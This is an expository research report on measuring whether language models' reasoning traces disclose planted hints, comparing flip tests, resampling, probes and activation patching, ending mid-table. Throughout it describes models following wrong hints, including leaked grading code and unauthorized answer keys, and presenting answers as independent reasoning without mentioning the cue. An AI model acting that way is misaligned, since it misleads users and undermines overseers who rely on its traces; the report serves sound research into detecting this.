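# Agreement Between Measures of Unstated Cue Influence on Language Models

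## Unstated cues and four ways of measuring their influence

Large language models usually work through a hard question in writing before they answer it. This report calls that writing the trace; other names are chain of thought, CoT and scratchpad. People read traces to find out why a model gave a particular answer, and AI safety researchers hope to catch bad behavior by reading them. Both uses assume that whatever influenced the answer appears in the trace, but often it doesn't. A remark in the prompt can change a model's answer, while the new answer appears in the trace as the result of ordinary reasoning about the question. Researchers have four main ways of looking for such cases, and the four may not find the same ones.

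In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans gave QwQ-32b-Preview a question from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions used to test models. They call QwQ-32b-Preview a reasoning model, meaning a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to solve reasoning tasks. The question asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Of the four options, the model chose (A) Mississippian, which is correct. When Chua and Evans added a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B) Hohokam, the model chose (B).

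They print two traces that end in (B). In one, called the open trace here, the model first favors Mississippian, then mentions the professor and writes, "I should respect the professor's choice". In the other, called the silent trace, the model links the Hohokam to the temple mounds and to maize and squash, and doesn't mention the professor.

The professor's sentence is a cue, meaning anything in the prompt that can shift the answer without bearing on the merits of the question. An expert's opinion would normally bear on the merits, but this one doesn't because the experimenters decided which option the professor backs. The sentence is also a hint, because it points to one particular option. A candidate's name on a resume is a cue but not a hint, because it can shift a hiring recommendation without pointing to a particular answer. One condition in *Lie to Me* (2026) gives a hint without words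 by reordering the options so that the target is always at (A).

In a flip, as in the example above, the model gives the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. Verbalization is a statement in the trace that the cue played a part in the answer. Merely repeating the professor's sentence doesn't count unless a study adopts a looser rule. The open trace verbalizes the hint, but the silent trace doesn't, so it is an unverbalized flip, which most behavioral studies call unfaithful. In the field, a "faithful" trace is one that gives a true account of how the model reached its answer, and no single test establishes that.

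### Where the hint experiment comes from

Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman introduced the design in 2023. In one version of the experiment, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A), then gave the model a new question where (A) was wrong. Biases of this sort cut accuracy by as much as 36%, averaged over 13 tasks, and in its traces the model justified the biased answers on other grounds. In a post about the paper, *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Turpin argues that planting a bias lets the experimenter make a claim about the real reason for the answer. Nobody can do that for an ordinary prompt. He calls the test necessary but not sufficient, which seems right, because a model that mentions one planted hint may still leave out everything else that influenced its answer.

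In 2025 a group around Yanda Chen at Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models. Anthropic's summary compares the hint to a note slipped to a student before an exam. There may be a problem if the student uses the note but writes down only a tidy derivation. When the models used a hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Those models are now old, but a 2026 replication on thirty models, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, found that all thirty still follow wrong hints, and that the measured rate of mentioning them depends on the model and on who judges the trace.

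### The same question under four measures

Chua and Evans used the temple-mound question for a flip test. The readings below for the other three measures illustrate what each would record.

In the flip test, the experimenter asks the question with and without the hint and compares the answers. If the answer changes (a flip), a second language model, the judge, classifies the trace as verbalizing the hint or not. Chua and Evans count a trace as verbalized only if it describes the hint's effect on the choice, roughly by implying that the model would otherwise have chosen differently. The temple-mound question counts as a flip, the open trace as verbalized and the silent trace as unverbalized. Some flips are unrelated to the hint, because randomness and small differences in the prompt also changed the answer in about 1% to 5% of cases.

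Resampling means regenerating the reasoning many times from a chosen point to see how the distribution of answers changes. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) apply it to hints in *Thought Branches*. They take a silent trace, cut it after some sentence, and paste the beginning under the same question with the hint removed. The model continues from there 100 times, and they count how often it ends at the hinted option. Then they cut one sentence later and repeat. For the temple-mound question, the result would be a curve showing how often the model answers (B) after each successive sentence of the trace. A companion post, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, gives an illustrative reading in which the first eight sentences of a 30-sentence trace raise the frequency of the hinted answer from 10% to 30%. The curve has no built-in threshold for counting a trace as a "case", so someone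 has to choose one.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, get their labels by running thousands of questions with and without hints. A response is "motivated" if the model switches to the hinted option, "resistant" if it keeps its own answer, and "aligned" if it gives the hinted option with or without the hint. (If the professor had backed (A), the temple-mound response would be aligned.) The probe uses the activations from just before the first word of the trace or just after the last one. Once trained, it needs only the hinted run, and it would give the silent trace a single score for "motivated". Mirtaheri and Belkin use a keyword filter to drop traces that mention the hint, so the open trace would be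 excluded.

Causal intervention changes something in the computation and checks what happens to the answer. The usual form is activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. As *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes it, the experimenter replaces the activation at one layer and one token with its counterpart from a different prompt. If that activation is responsible for the output, the output should change to what the other prompt would have produced. For the temple-mound question, the run without the professor supplies the activations and the run with the professor receives them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, score such a patch by how much of the original preference it brings back:

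$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}$$

Here *m* is the model's raw score for the correct option minus its raw score for the hinted one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *m* is 3 without the professor in the prompt and −1 with the professor, and that a patch at some layer raises it from −1 to 1. Then *R* is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, so the patch undoes half of the hint's effect. *R* describes the patched site and doesn't depend on whether the trace mentions the professor.

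A patch can also change the answer because the patched site matters for fluent generation, even if the site doesn't carry the cue's identity. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which is about whether a model's explanation of its own answer has any access to the cue, raises this problem and proposes swapping in the representation of a different cue. In the running example, that means copying activations from a run in which the professor backs (C) and checking whether the output moves toward (C) more than it does after a comparable patch that carries no information about the option. Without a control of this kind, a positive patching result shows that the site is important but doesn't establish that it carries the cue.

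Experimenters can also intervene on the text by giving the model a trace it wrote for a different prompt. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, combine prompts and traces in this way to split a hint's effect into a direct effect, which bypasses the trace, and an indirect effect, which passes through it. Both are averages over a group of questions, so neither measures the hint's effect in the particular case of the silent trace.

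| Measure | Question it answers | Unit it scores | Access it needs | Label it yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip test | Does the answer move to the hinted option, and does the trace report the hint's role? | A question asked twice, and the trace of the hinted run | Prompts, answers and trace text | Flip or no flip; verbalized or unverbalized |
| Resampling | How far does the text up to this point push the model toward the hinted option? | A sentence, or the trace up to that sentence | The raw trace and a way to make the model continue from it | Change in how often the hinted answer comes up |
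| Probe | Do the activations resemble those of earlier flips? | One trace, at a chosen layer and token | Activations, and flip labels for training | A score for "motivated" |
| Causal intervention | Does changing this part of the computation change the hint's effect? | An activation site, or a group average for direct and indirect effects | A way to overwrite activations; for direct and indirect effects, a way to swap traces and read answer probabilities | Restoration score, or size of effect |

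The access column shows what access each measure requires, which determines who can run it. Li and colleagues distinguish four tiers: the internal computation, the raw trace, a processed trace such as a provider's summary, and the explanation shown to the user. Several companies now release only summaries. Outsiders can still run a flip test on those models, though the summary may have omitted the one sentence about the professor, but they cannot run the other measures.

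### Disclosure and dependence

Disclosure and dependence are two properties of a trace that are often confused. Disclosure is whether the trace reports the factors that influenced the answer, and dependence is whether the answer causally depends on the text of the trace.

The silent trace doesn't mention the professor, but it links the Hohokam to the mounds, which supports (B) for any reader who accepts the link. If we delete the professor's sentence from the temple-mound question, paste the trace under it, and the model answers (B), the hint's influence must have come through the words of the trace.

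Macar and colleagues ran the transplant on 40 questions with a professor hint, using a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the pasted sentences reliably raised the rate of the hinted answer. Zaman and Srivastava also used the professor hint and found indirect effects above zero for traces without verbalization, in all three of their smaller models and on all three tasks. They conclude that the flip test measures whether a trace reports the hint, and that a trace that omits it may be incomplete without misrepresenting the computation. Turpin's post describes the reason for an answer as the explanation in the trace plus the reason the model produced that explanation, and notes that only the explanation is visible.

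The reverse can also happen. Suppose the experimenter deletes the open trace, leaves the professor's sentence in the prompt, and asks for an immediate answer. The model may well say (B) again. In that case, the trace disclosed the hint, but the model didn't need the trace to reach its answer.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much answers depend on the trace by cutting traces short, inserting mistakes into them, rewording them, or replacing them with rows of dots. The trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, and more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. The step-removal score is a finer-grained version of these tests. It measures how much the probability of the answer changes when a single reasoning step is deleted. If deleting the Hohokam sentence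 lowered the probability of (B) from 0.9 to 0.4 (invented numbers again), that step would score 0.5.

A trace can be faithful and still get a low score. A forum post, *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes the easy case, where the model has in effect worked out the answer before it writes anything. The trace may then describe that process accurately, but deleting it changes nothing because the process determines the answer directly. A high score doesn't establish faithfulness either, since the answer could depend on something in the text other than its plain meaning, such as a hidden code.

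Some experiments are designed to measure dependence and disclosure separately. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) first establishes dependence by planting text in the trace and showing that the output changes. It then asks the model, 30,000 times, why it left an expected item off its list, and counts the replies that give the planted reasoning as the cause. This count measures disclosure after the fact, which differs slightly from disclosure in the trace but is clearly distinct from dependence.

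Missing disclosure also does not show an intent to hide. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) labels 348 of 690 model continuations "not disclosed" but explicitly does not treat that as the prevalence of hidden reasoning. The label describes the recorded text, and the cue may have had no influence on some of those answers.

### When a disagreement is an error

Suppose the flip test labels the silent trace an unverbalized flip, resampling shows a steep rise toward (B), and a patch at layer 20 restores nothing. All three results can be correct, because the hint may act through many sites that each contribute too little for any single patch to have much effect. Li and colleagues found something similar with professor hints. They easily detected the change in the answers but could not isolate a compact site responsible for it in seven patching analyses. They note that such a site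 may still exist.

Differences in the unit can also make measures disagree, though less noticeably. Suppose the hint raises the share of runs that answer (B) from 10% to 30%. Resampling with enough runs will show this effect clearly. A flip test with one run per prompt records a flip only if the unhinted run does not answer (B) and the hinted run does, which happens in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of pairs. In the other 73%, it records no flip, which is correct for the two runs compared.

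Definitions of disclosure also differ. *Many Perturbations* counts a trace as disclosing if it acknowledges that the cue helped to verify an answer. The thirty-model replication instructs its judge to reject traces that mention the hint only as a final check. A trace that reaches (B) by reasoning and then adds that the professor's opinion confirms the answer could therefore pass the first rule and fail the second, even if both judges follow their instructions.

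A disagreement between two measures can therefore be called an error only if both make a claim about the same thing in the same case, and something independent of both can settle which claim is true. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probe comes close to allowing this, because its score predicts what the model would answer without the hint. If the probe labels the silent trace "aligned", one can ask the temple-mound question 100 times without the professor's hint. If the model answers (A) nearly every time, the probe is wrong. The same 100 runs can also show that a flip label is wrong. No comparable check exists for the claim that "the trace reflects the model's real reasoning", at least while nobody can write down what that reasoning was.

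Studies that compare measures mostly report one of two statistics. One is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The correction matters when positive cases are rare. If two measures each flag one trace in ten, they will agree on 82% of traces by chance, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44. Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.56 between two human judges of the same security analyses, and about 0.15 between a jury of language models and either human.

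AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Unlike kappa, AUROC treats one of the two measures being compared as the truth. For probes, that measure is usually the flip test, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 agrees well with the flip test's labels, including any that are wrong.

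## Flip tests that label the same traces differently

A flip test requires deciding whether the hint changed the answer and whether the trace reports that it did. The published share of DeepSeek R1's flips with a verbalized hint ranges from 39% to 95%. Some of that spread comes from differences in the hints and the model version. Young (2026) removed those differences in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* by running three classifiers on the same traces.

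### Three classifiers on the same traces

The traces come from the companion study *Lie to Me*. Twelve open-weight models (models that anyone can download) answered 498 questions, 300 from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each type of hint. The hints pointed to a wrong option that Young picked at random. He kept the 10,276 runs in which the answer changed to the hinted option.

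The simplest classifier searches a trace for 38 text patterns, such as a phrase saying that the professor suggested something. The "pipeline" runs the same search and labels every trace with a match as faithful. A panel of three language models then labels the remaining traces by majority vote. In the last classifier, a single judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, labels every trace. Young asked both the panel and Sonnet whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the trace depends on it to reach the answer.

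The pattern search labeled 74.4% of the traces faithful, the pipeline 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%, a spread of 12.9 points. The pipeline can't score lower than the pattern search, because it accepts every hit and can then label other traces faithful too. The panel received only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, roughly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the median trace length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens across the models.

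The table compares the pipeline with Sonnet. It leaves out the pattern search because Young's hint-type rates for that classifier average about 82%, which doesn't match his overall figure of 74.4%.

| Hint | Traces | Faithful per pipeline | Faithful per Sonnet | Faithful per pipeline only | Faithful per Sonnet only | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (a professor backs the option) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
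| Consistency (the model supposedly chose it before) | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata (tags contain an answer key) | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Grader (the automatic grader expects it) | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| Unethical (someone got it through unauthorized access) | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% | 2,046 | 722 | 0.28 |

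For the professor hint, the two classifiers agree on 56.5% of traces. Two unrelated classifiers with the same totals would agree on 53.7%, so kappa is only 0.06. The labels are still related, since the columns of one-sided cases show that the pipeline accepts all but two of the 1,097 traces that Sonnet accepts. Kappa is low because Sonnet is much stricter about this hint. Given how many traces each classifier accepts, kappa would be only 0.064 even if the pipeline accepted all 1,097. The metadata hint has a higher kappa, but the disagreement runs in both directions, so making one classifier stricter or looser wouldn't reconcile them.

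Young describes a typical disputed trace, in which the model notes that the professor suggested B, says it will analyze the question carefully, and concludes that it also arrives at B. The pattern search accepts this trace because it mentions the professor. Sonnet rejects it because the model presents its answer as the result of independent work. Young considers both readings defensible, and the appropriate one depends on the use. The mention is enough for a monitor who only wants to know that a professor was in the prompt. But if the professor's suggestion did change the answer, the trace gives a false account of why the model chose B, and Sonnet's label is better. Sonnet's label also fits the definition of verbalization used here.

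Sonnet's labels aren't reliable enough to serve as ground truth either. In one of Young's metadata examples, the trace only describes an option as fitting "the expected format", and Sonnet labels this an implicit reference to the answer key, which seems too loose. Young had no human labels, so the error rates of all three classifiers are unknown.

The choice of classifier also changes which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve under the pipeline, with 98.9% of its traces faithful, and seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.67, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.16 to 0.90) because there are only twelve models. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable across the two classifiers, which is true of the bottom two places but hard to reconcile with Qwen3.5-27B's drop from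 first to seventh.

### Thinking text and answer text

Results also depend on which text the classifier reads. Reasoning models write a long thinking text, then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both texts for keywords related to the hint in 10,506 cases from the same experiment. This set adds the hint that reorders the options.

In 32.4% of cases both texts contain a keyword, in 55.4% only the thinking text does, in 0.5% only the answer text does, and in 11.8% neither does. The measured rate of hint acknowledgment is therefore about 88% in the thinking texts and 33% in the answers. The difference is largest for GPT-OSS-120B, where 93% of the thinking texts contain a keyword but none of the 819 answers do. For Qwen3.5-27B, only 19.6% of cases have a keyword in the thinking text alone.

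The 88% probably overstates the rate of verbalization. The keywords include "source", "pattern", "consistent" and "evaluation", which are common in ordinary reasoning about exam questions, and a text of several thousand words has more chances to contain one than a short answer does. An answer that omits the hint doesn't show concealment either, since users rarely expect an answer to recount everything the model considered. Young hypothesizes that rewards based only on correct answers teach models to leave hints out of the visible text, but this experiment can't test that.

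The professor hint is the most openly acknowledged of the six in this count. Both texts mention the professor in 58.8% of cases, and neither does in 2.4%. Under Sonnet, the same hint had the second-lowest rate of faithful traces. Young warns that the reversal may come from the instruments. The table above makes that likely, because it shows hundreds of traces in which the model names the professor and then claims to have reached the answer independently.

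### How many flips the hint causes

All these percentages are based on the assumption that the hint changed the answer in every case. *Lie to Me* infers this from one run without the hint and one with it, and does not correct for chance. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of these flips would have happened without the hint.

Let *p*₀ be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer without the hint, and *p*₁ the probability that it does so with the hint. If the two runs are independent, they show a flip when the unhinted run misses the hinted answer and the hinted run gives it:

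$$P(\text{flip}) = (1-p_0)\,p_1$$

Suppose *p*₀ is 0.3 and *p*₁ is 0.5. Flips then appear in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of pairs. If the hint has no effect, so that *p*₁ is also 0.3, flips still appear in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of pairs.

How many of the hinted answers are due to the hint? Imagine 100 runs with the hint, each with its own random draws. In the example, 50 of them end at the hinted answer. If we could repeat each run with the same draws and no hint, about 30 of the 100 would end there. So at most 30 of the 50 would have given the hinted answer anyway, and at least 20 gave it because of the hint. In general, the share of hinted answers due to the hint is at least

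$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

which here is 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%. The share is exactly 40% if the hint never turns a run away from the hinted option, and higher if it sometimes does. Because the unhinted run is independent of the hinted one, the same bound applies to the flips. Of the 35 flips in 100 pairs, at least 14 come from the hint, and up to 21 do not.

In this example, a model whose traces mention the hint if and only if it changed the answer could mention it in as few as 14 of its 35 flips. The flip test would then count 60% of the flips as unfaithful, even though every trace was accurate. Zaman and Srivastava argue on other grounds that the hint test overstates unfaithfulness, and chance flips add to the overstatement.

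The problem is probably smaller in Young's data than in this example. His models answered between 68% and 91% of the questions correctly without a hint, so they rarely chose the wrong option he had drawn. He also ran them at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. This should remove most of the randomness, although in the thirty-model replication one commercial provider's outputs still varied a lot at that setting.

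The results for the weakest hint in his experiment, reordering the options, are more doubtful. Reordering produced 186 cases in 5,976 runs, or 3.1%. Chua and Evans's test had a chance-change rate of 1% to 5%, so many of the 186 may have nothing to do with the hint.

Young's papers also describe case selection differently. *Lie to Me* requires the unhinted answer to differ from the hinted option, while the keyword paper describes its cases only as answers that match the hinted option and not the correct one. Dropping the requirement should have added about 2,000 cases, because the models got about a fifth of the questions wrong without a hint, and roughly a third of those errors should have matched the randomly chosen hinted option. But for the five hint types that both papers cover, the totals differ by just 44, so one of the descriptions is probably imprecise. If neither set required the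 unhinted answer to differ, about a fifth of the traces involve no flip.

### Correcting for chance

One remedy is to choose questions on which chance flips are rare. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and makes the hint point to a wrong answer. The questions are also open-ended, with no short list of options, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. These choices push *p*₀ toward zero, so nearly every flip is due to the hint.

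Chen's group at Anthropic kept multiple-choice questions and corrected the result. As *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes it, their score includes a normalization factor α, between 0 and 1, for answers that flipped by chance. The correction assumes that switches unrelated to the hint land evenly across the options. Given that assumption, switches to options that nobody hinted at show how much chance switching there is. With *n* options, there are *n* − 2 that are neither the model's original answer nor the hinted one. If *p* is the rate of switches to the hinted option and *q* the combined rate of switches to those others, then chance accounts for *q* / (*n* − 2) of *p*, and the share of flips due to the hint is

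$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model switches to the hinted option on 20% of four-option questions and to one of the other two options on 4%. Chance accounts for 2 of the 20 points, so α is 0.9. If the model verbalizes 36% of the flips, the corrected score is 36 / 0.9 = 40%.

The assumption is reasonable for wrong hints when the experimenter picks the hinted option at random and the model's original answer was correct. The model is more likely to choose some wrong options than others, but over many questions this affects hinted and unhinted options equally. The assumption fails for correct hints, which can only produce a flip on questions the model first got wrong. When a model answers such a question again, it tends to move toward the correct answer, which is also the hinted one, so the correction underestimates chance switching. The correction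 can also overestimate chance switching, because a hint might make the model switch to a third option, which the formula counts as noise.

A more basic limit is that α corrects only an average. We can use it to estimate that one flip in ten was probably accidental, but not to identify which one, so the labels on individual traces don't change. The accidental flips therefore remain in the data when someone trains a probe on those labels or checks another measure against them case by case.

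Adding any sentence to a prompt can change the answer, even a sentence that favors no option, so comparing the hinted prompt with the bare question mixes this effect with the effect of the hint's content. A placebo edit separates the two by replacing the hint with a neutral sentence. For the temple-mound question, the placebo could say that a Stanford professor has read the question, without reporting what the professor thinks. If the model answers (B) 30% of the time without the sentence, 35% with the placebo and 50% with the professor's opinion (these numbers are also invented), then 15 of the 20 percentage points come from the opinion.

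The experimenter could also keep the sentence and change only the letter, so that the professor backs (C). This controls the wording tightly. But the professor's support for (C) will probably draw answers away from (B), so the comparison measures the effect of backing (B) rather than (C), which is larger than the effect of backing (B) rather than saying nothing.

### Influence that never flips an answer

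The flip test also misses influence, especially when the model already favors the hinted option. If a hint raises the probability of that option from 90% to 99%, it cuts the chance of any other answer by nine tenths. Yet flips appear in 9.9% of pairs, barely more than the 9% expected if the hint had no effect.

A hint that matches the answer a model would have given anyway can still alter its reasoning. Cornish and Rogers, cited in *Lie to Me*, gave DeepSeek R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. It also rechecked its answers significantly less often after a helpful hint. A model that stops checking because the prompt has confirmed its answer has responded to the hint, even if its answer would have been the same without one. A dataset of flips excludes such cases, so an unhinted answer that matches the hint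 shouldn't count as evidence that the hint had no influence.

### Recent models, and correct against incorrect hints

Anthropic had said in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, that hint tests no longer worked because recent Claude models rarely used the hints. The thirty-model replication contradicts this. It covered ten Claude models, ten GPT models, four Gemini models and six open-weight models. Newer Claude models follow incorrect hints less often than the models Chen's group tested, though Claude Fable 5 has the highest rate in the Claude line. The newest GPT-5.6 and Gemini Flash models follow incorrect hints most often.

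The effect depends heavily on the type of hint. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a user who says "I think the answer is (X)" has almost no effect when X is wrong, so a test with only this hint would have confirmed the system card. But a snippet of leaked grading code has the largest effect of the six hints, and a small square that marks the hinted option in ten worked examples still succeeds on 24% of eligible questions.

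All thirty models verbalize incorrect hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 points. Two artifacts could produce such a gap. First, when the hint is correct, a trace may mention it and also contain sound reasoning, so the judge can't tell whether the model needed the hint. Counting any mention of the hint as verbalization avoids this problem and leaves a median gap of about 21 points. Second, a model may switch to the correct answer by chance rather than because of the hint. Asked again without a hint, Sonnet 4.5 solved about 15% of the questions it had first got wrong, and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. When the replication dropped every question that the model solved in any of five unhinted attempts, about 41% of the set, the gap shrank to 19 points. The gap persisted for all thirty models under either check.

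So roughly half of the original gap may be an artifact. The rest looks real, though the samples are small. Most models had only 14 to 63 usable correct-hint questions from MMLU and 11 to 83 from GPQA. One plausible explanation for the remaining gap is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own reasoning, so the model has to address the conflict in its trace, while a correct hint creates no conflict.

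For many recent models, including all the GPT and Gemini models and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, the judge saw only a summary of the reasoning. GPT-5 verbalizes hints fairly often and the GPT-5.6 models rarely do, but the drop could come from the model, the summarizer, or both. Comparisons with older models whose full traces are available are therefore unreliable. Comparisons between correct and incorrect hints within one model are more reliable, provided the summarizer treats the two alike.

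The results also depend on the judge. Claude 3 Opus, a model from the period of the original work, labeled far fewer of R1's traces faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did, and its rate was close to the 39% that Chen's group had reported. In one disputed case, an 87-year-old patient refuses insulin, and a piece of leaked code gives the answer as (B), a court-appointed guardian. In its thinking text, R1 argues at length for (C), respecting her refusal. It returns to the code several times and at one point proposes using its answer, but still ends on (C). The visible response then argues for (B) and doesn't mention the code. Opus 4.8 labeled the case faithful and Claude 3 Opus did not. Opus 4.8 seems closer to the truth about the thinking text, where the code is the most obvious reason for the switch. But a user who saw only the visible response would have no way of knowing about the code.

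An automated research system ran these experiments, and the author is about 85% confident that all the basic conclusions are accurate. One result didn't replicate. R1 followed incorrect hints far less often than in the original work, and the author couldn't find out why.

### Where the cue is placed

Hint tests nearly always put the cue in the user's message. An AI agent that reads email or searches files also encounters cues in tool returns, the text that comes back when the model calls another program. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compares the two locations using a test called FACE-Eval. The model has to give an opinion on a contested matter, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the same evidence of the user's own view appears either in the user's message or in a tool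 return. This evidence is either an explicit summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer it.

The main score is the share of cue-following answers whose trace includes a stated decision to tailor the response to the preference. A mention of the user's politics alone doesn't count. Gema and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, and all 15 scored higher when the cue was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also scored higher with explicit cues than with raw material. A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, gave every model a higher score, which changed some rankings, but the main findings held. Judges may therefore agree better about differences between cues within one model than about absolute rates.

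The score leaves out answers that didn't follow the cue, so the study also reports unverbalized adoption:

$$\text{UAR} = \text{CFR} \times (1 - \text{VCR})$$

CFR is the share of all cued answers that follow the preference, and VCR is the main score. OLMo's results show why both are needed. Its traces rarely state the decision when the cue comes from a tool, but its answers rarely follow such cues either, so unverbalized adoption stays low. Unverbalized adoption was 3 to 21 points higher for tool returns in all 15 models.

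A system prompt that told models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. The narrowing in the three Qwen models was hardly an improvement, because it came mostly from a rise in unverbalized adoption for user messages.

Answers can match the cue by chance, which complicates these results as it does the flip test. Gema and colleagues keep a case only if the model took no firm position in a matching run without the cue. That shows the model was undecided, but not that the cue determined which side it later took. Each question has only two predefined sides, and the test plants cues for both, so a model that always favored one side would match the cue half the time. Pooled over the models, answers matched the cue in 43% to 58% of cases, least often for raw material in tool returns. If tool returns influence models less, more of the matches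 there are coincidences, and a trace for a coincidental match is accurate if it doesn't mention tailoring. Part of the gap in disclosure could therefore be a gap in influence. Because every scenario comes with a cue for each side, one could check this directly by comparing how often the answer favors one side when the cue supports it and when the cue supports the other.

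## Unmentioned hints retested by corrupting, unlearning and swapping the reasoning

A trace that omits a hint may still contain the reasoning that produced the answer, but a flip test can't detect this. Zaman and Srivastava therefore used other measures to score nearly 8,000 cases from three small models in which a hint changed the answer but the trace didn't mention it. Many of the traces passed, and they conclude that a trace without the hint is often incomplete rather than unfaithful. The paper came out in December 2025 and appeared at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

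### The traces and the judge

The three models are Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and gemma-3-4b, where the number before the B is the size in billions of parameters. They answered 2,376 school science questions from ARC-Easy, 500 from OpenbookQA, and 229 yes/no questions from StrategyQA, which require combining several facts. Zaman and Srivastava repeated part of the work on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA with Llama-3.3-70B and with Qwen-3-32B, the only reasoning model of the five.

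They used three hints. The Professor hint is the sentence about the Stanford professor. The Metadata hint gives the answer in XML tags. The Black Squares hint puts black squares next to the correct option in four worked examples and next to the hinted option in the new question. They drew the hinted option at random from the options the model had not chosen, so the hint was sometimes correct.

For the small models, about 80% or more of the flips were unverbalized under every hint, and nearly all were unverbalized under Metadata and Black Squares. The number of flips varied much more. On ARC-Easy, gemma switched to the hinted option on 2,282 questions under Metadata but on only 69 (2.9%) under Black Squares. The two Llama models switched on 2.9% and 4.0% of the questions under Black Squares. All three Black Squares rates fall within the range of chance changes that Chua and Evans saw, so many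 of these flips may be accidents.

The judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. Zaman and Srivastava labeled 100 flips by hand, and the judge's labels matched theirs on 80. By their labels, 16 of the 100 traces verbalized the hint. The judge found 5 of those, a recall of 31%. It also accepted 9 traces that they rejected, so its precision, the share of accepted traces that really verbalize the hint, was 5 out of 14, or 36%. Unrelated labels with the same totals would match on 74% of the traces, so kappa is only about 0.22. Judged against the human labels, the judge got 20 individual traces wrong, but its overall rate of 14% is close to the human rate of 16% because its 11 misses and 9 false acceptances nearly cancel.

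The 11 missed traces could weaken the argument. The judge labeled 86 traces "unfaithful", so about 13% of them did credit the hint. If such a trace passes another test, the two measures don't really disagree. Zaman and Srivastava tried GPT-4o as the judge, which cut the false acceptances from 9 to 1 but missed 12 verbalizing traces instead of 11. They then reran two of their tests, ellipsis replacement and unlearning, on traces that contain no hint words. The results barely changed, which answers the objection for those two tests.

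### Replacing the trace with an ellipsis

The filler-token test deletes the trace, puts "..." in its place, and asks for the answer again. The hint stays in the prompt. Let *a* be the answer with the hint and the full trace, and *b* the answer with the hint and the ellipsis. The score is

$$F_{\text{filler}} = \mathbf{1}[\,a \neq b\,]$$

which is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they are the same. A score of 1 counts as faithful. For the temple-mound question, the silent trace passes if the model stops answering (B) once the ellipsis replaces it.

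Lanham and colleagues introduced filler tokens to test whether the extra computation that a longer text allows would raise accuracy even if the text was meaningless. They tried strings of dots of many lengths, found no gain, and did not use the result to label single traces. They present each of their tests as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava use a single ellipsis because repeated filler was less reliable in their own benchmark of metrics. With only three dots in place of the trace, the model is practically answering immediately.

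The table adds up their counts over the three question sets. The column for unlearning belongs to the next test.

| Model | Hint | Unverbalized flips | Pass the filler test | Pass the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | Professor | 1,497 | 565 of 1,497 (38%) | 264 of 985 (27%) |
| gemma-3-4b | Metadata | 2,912 | 466 of 2,912 (16%) | 508 of 2,089 (24%) |
| gemma-3-4b | Black Squares | 161 | 77 of 161 (48%) | 37 of 81 (46%) |
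| Llama-3.2-3B | Professor | 280 | 89 of 280 (32%) | 133 of 173 (77%) |
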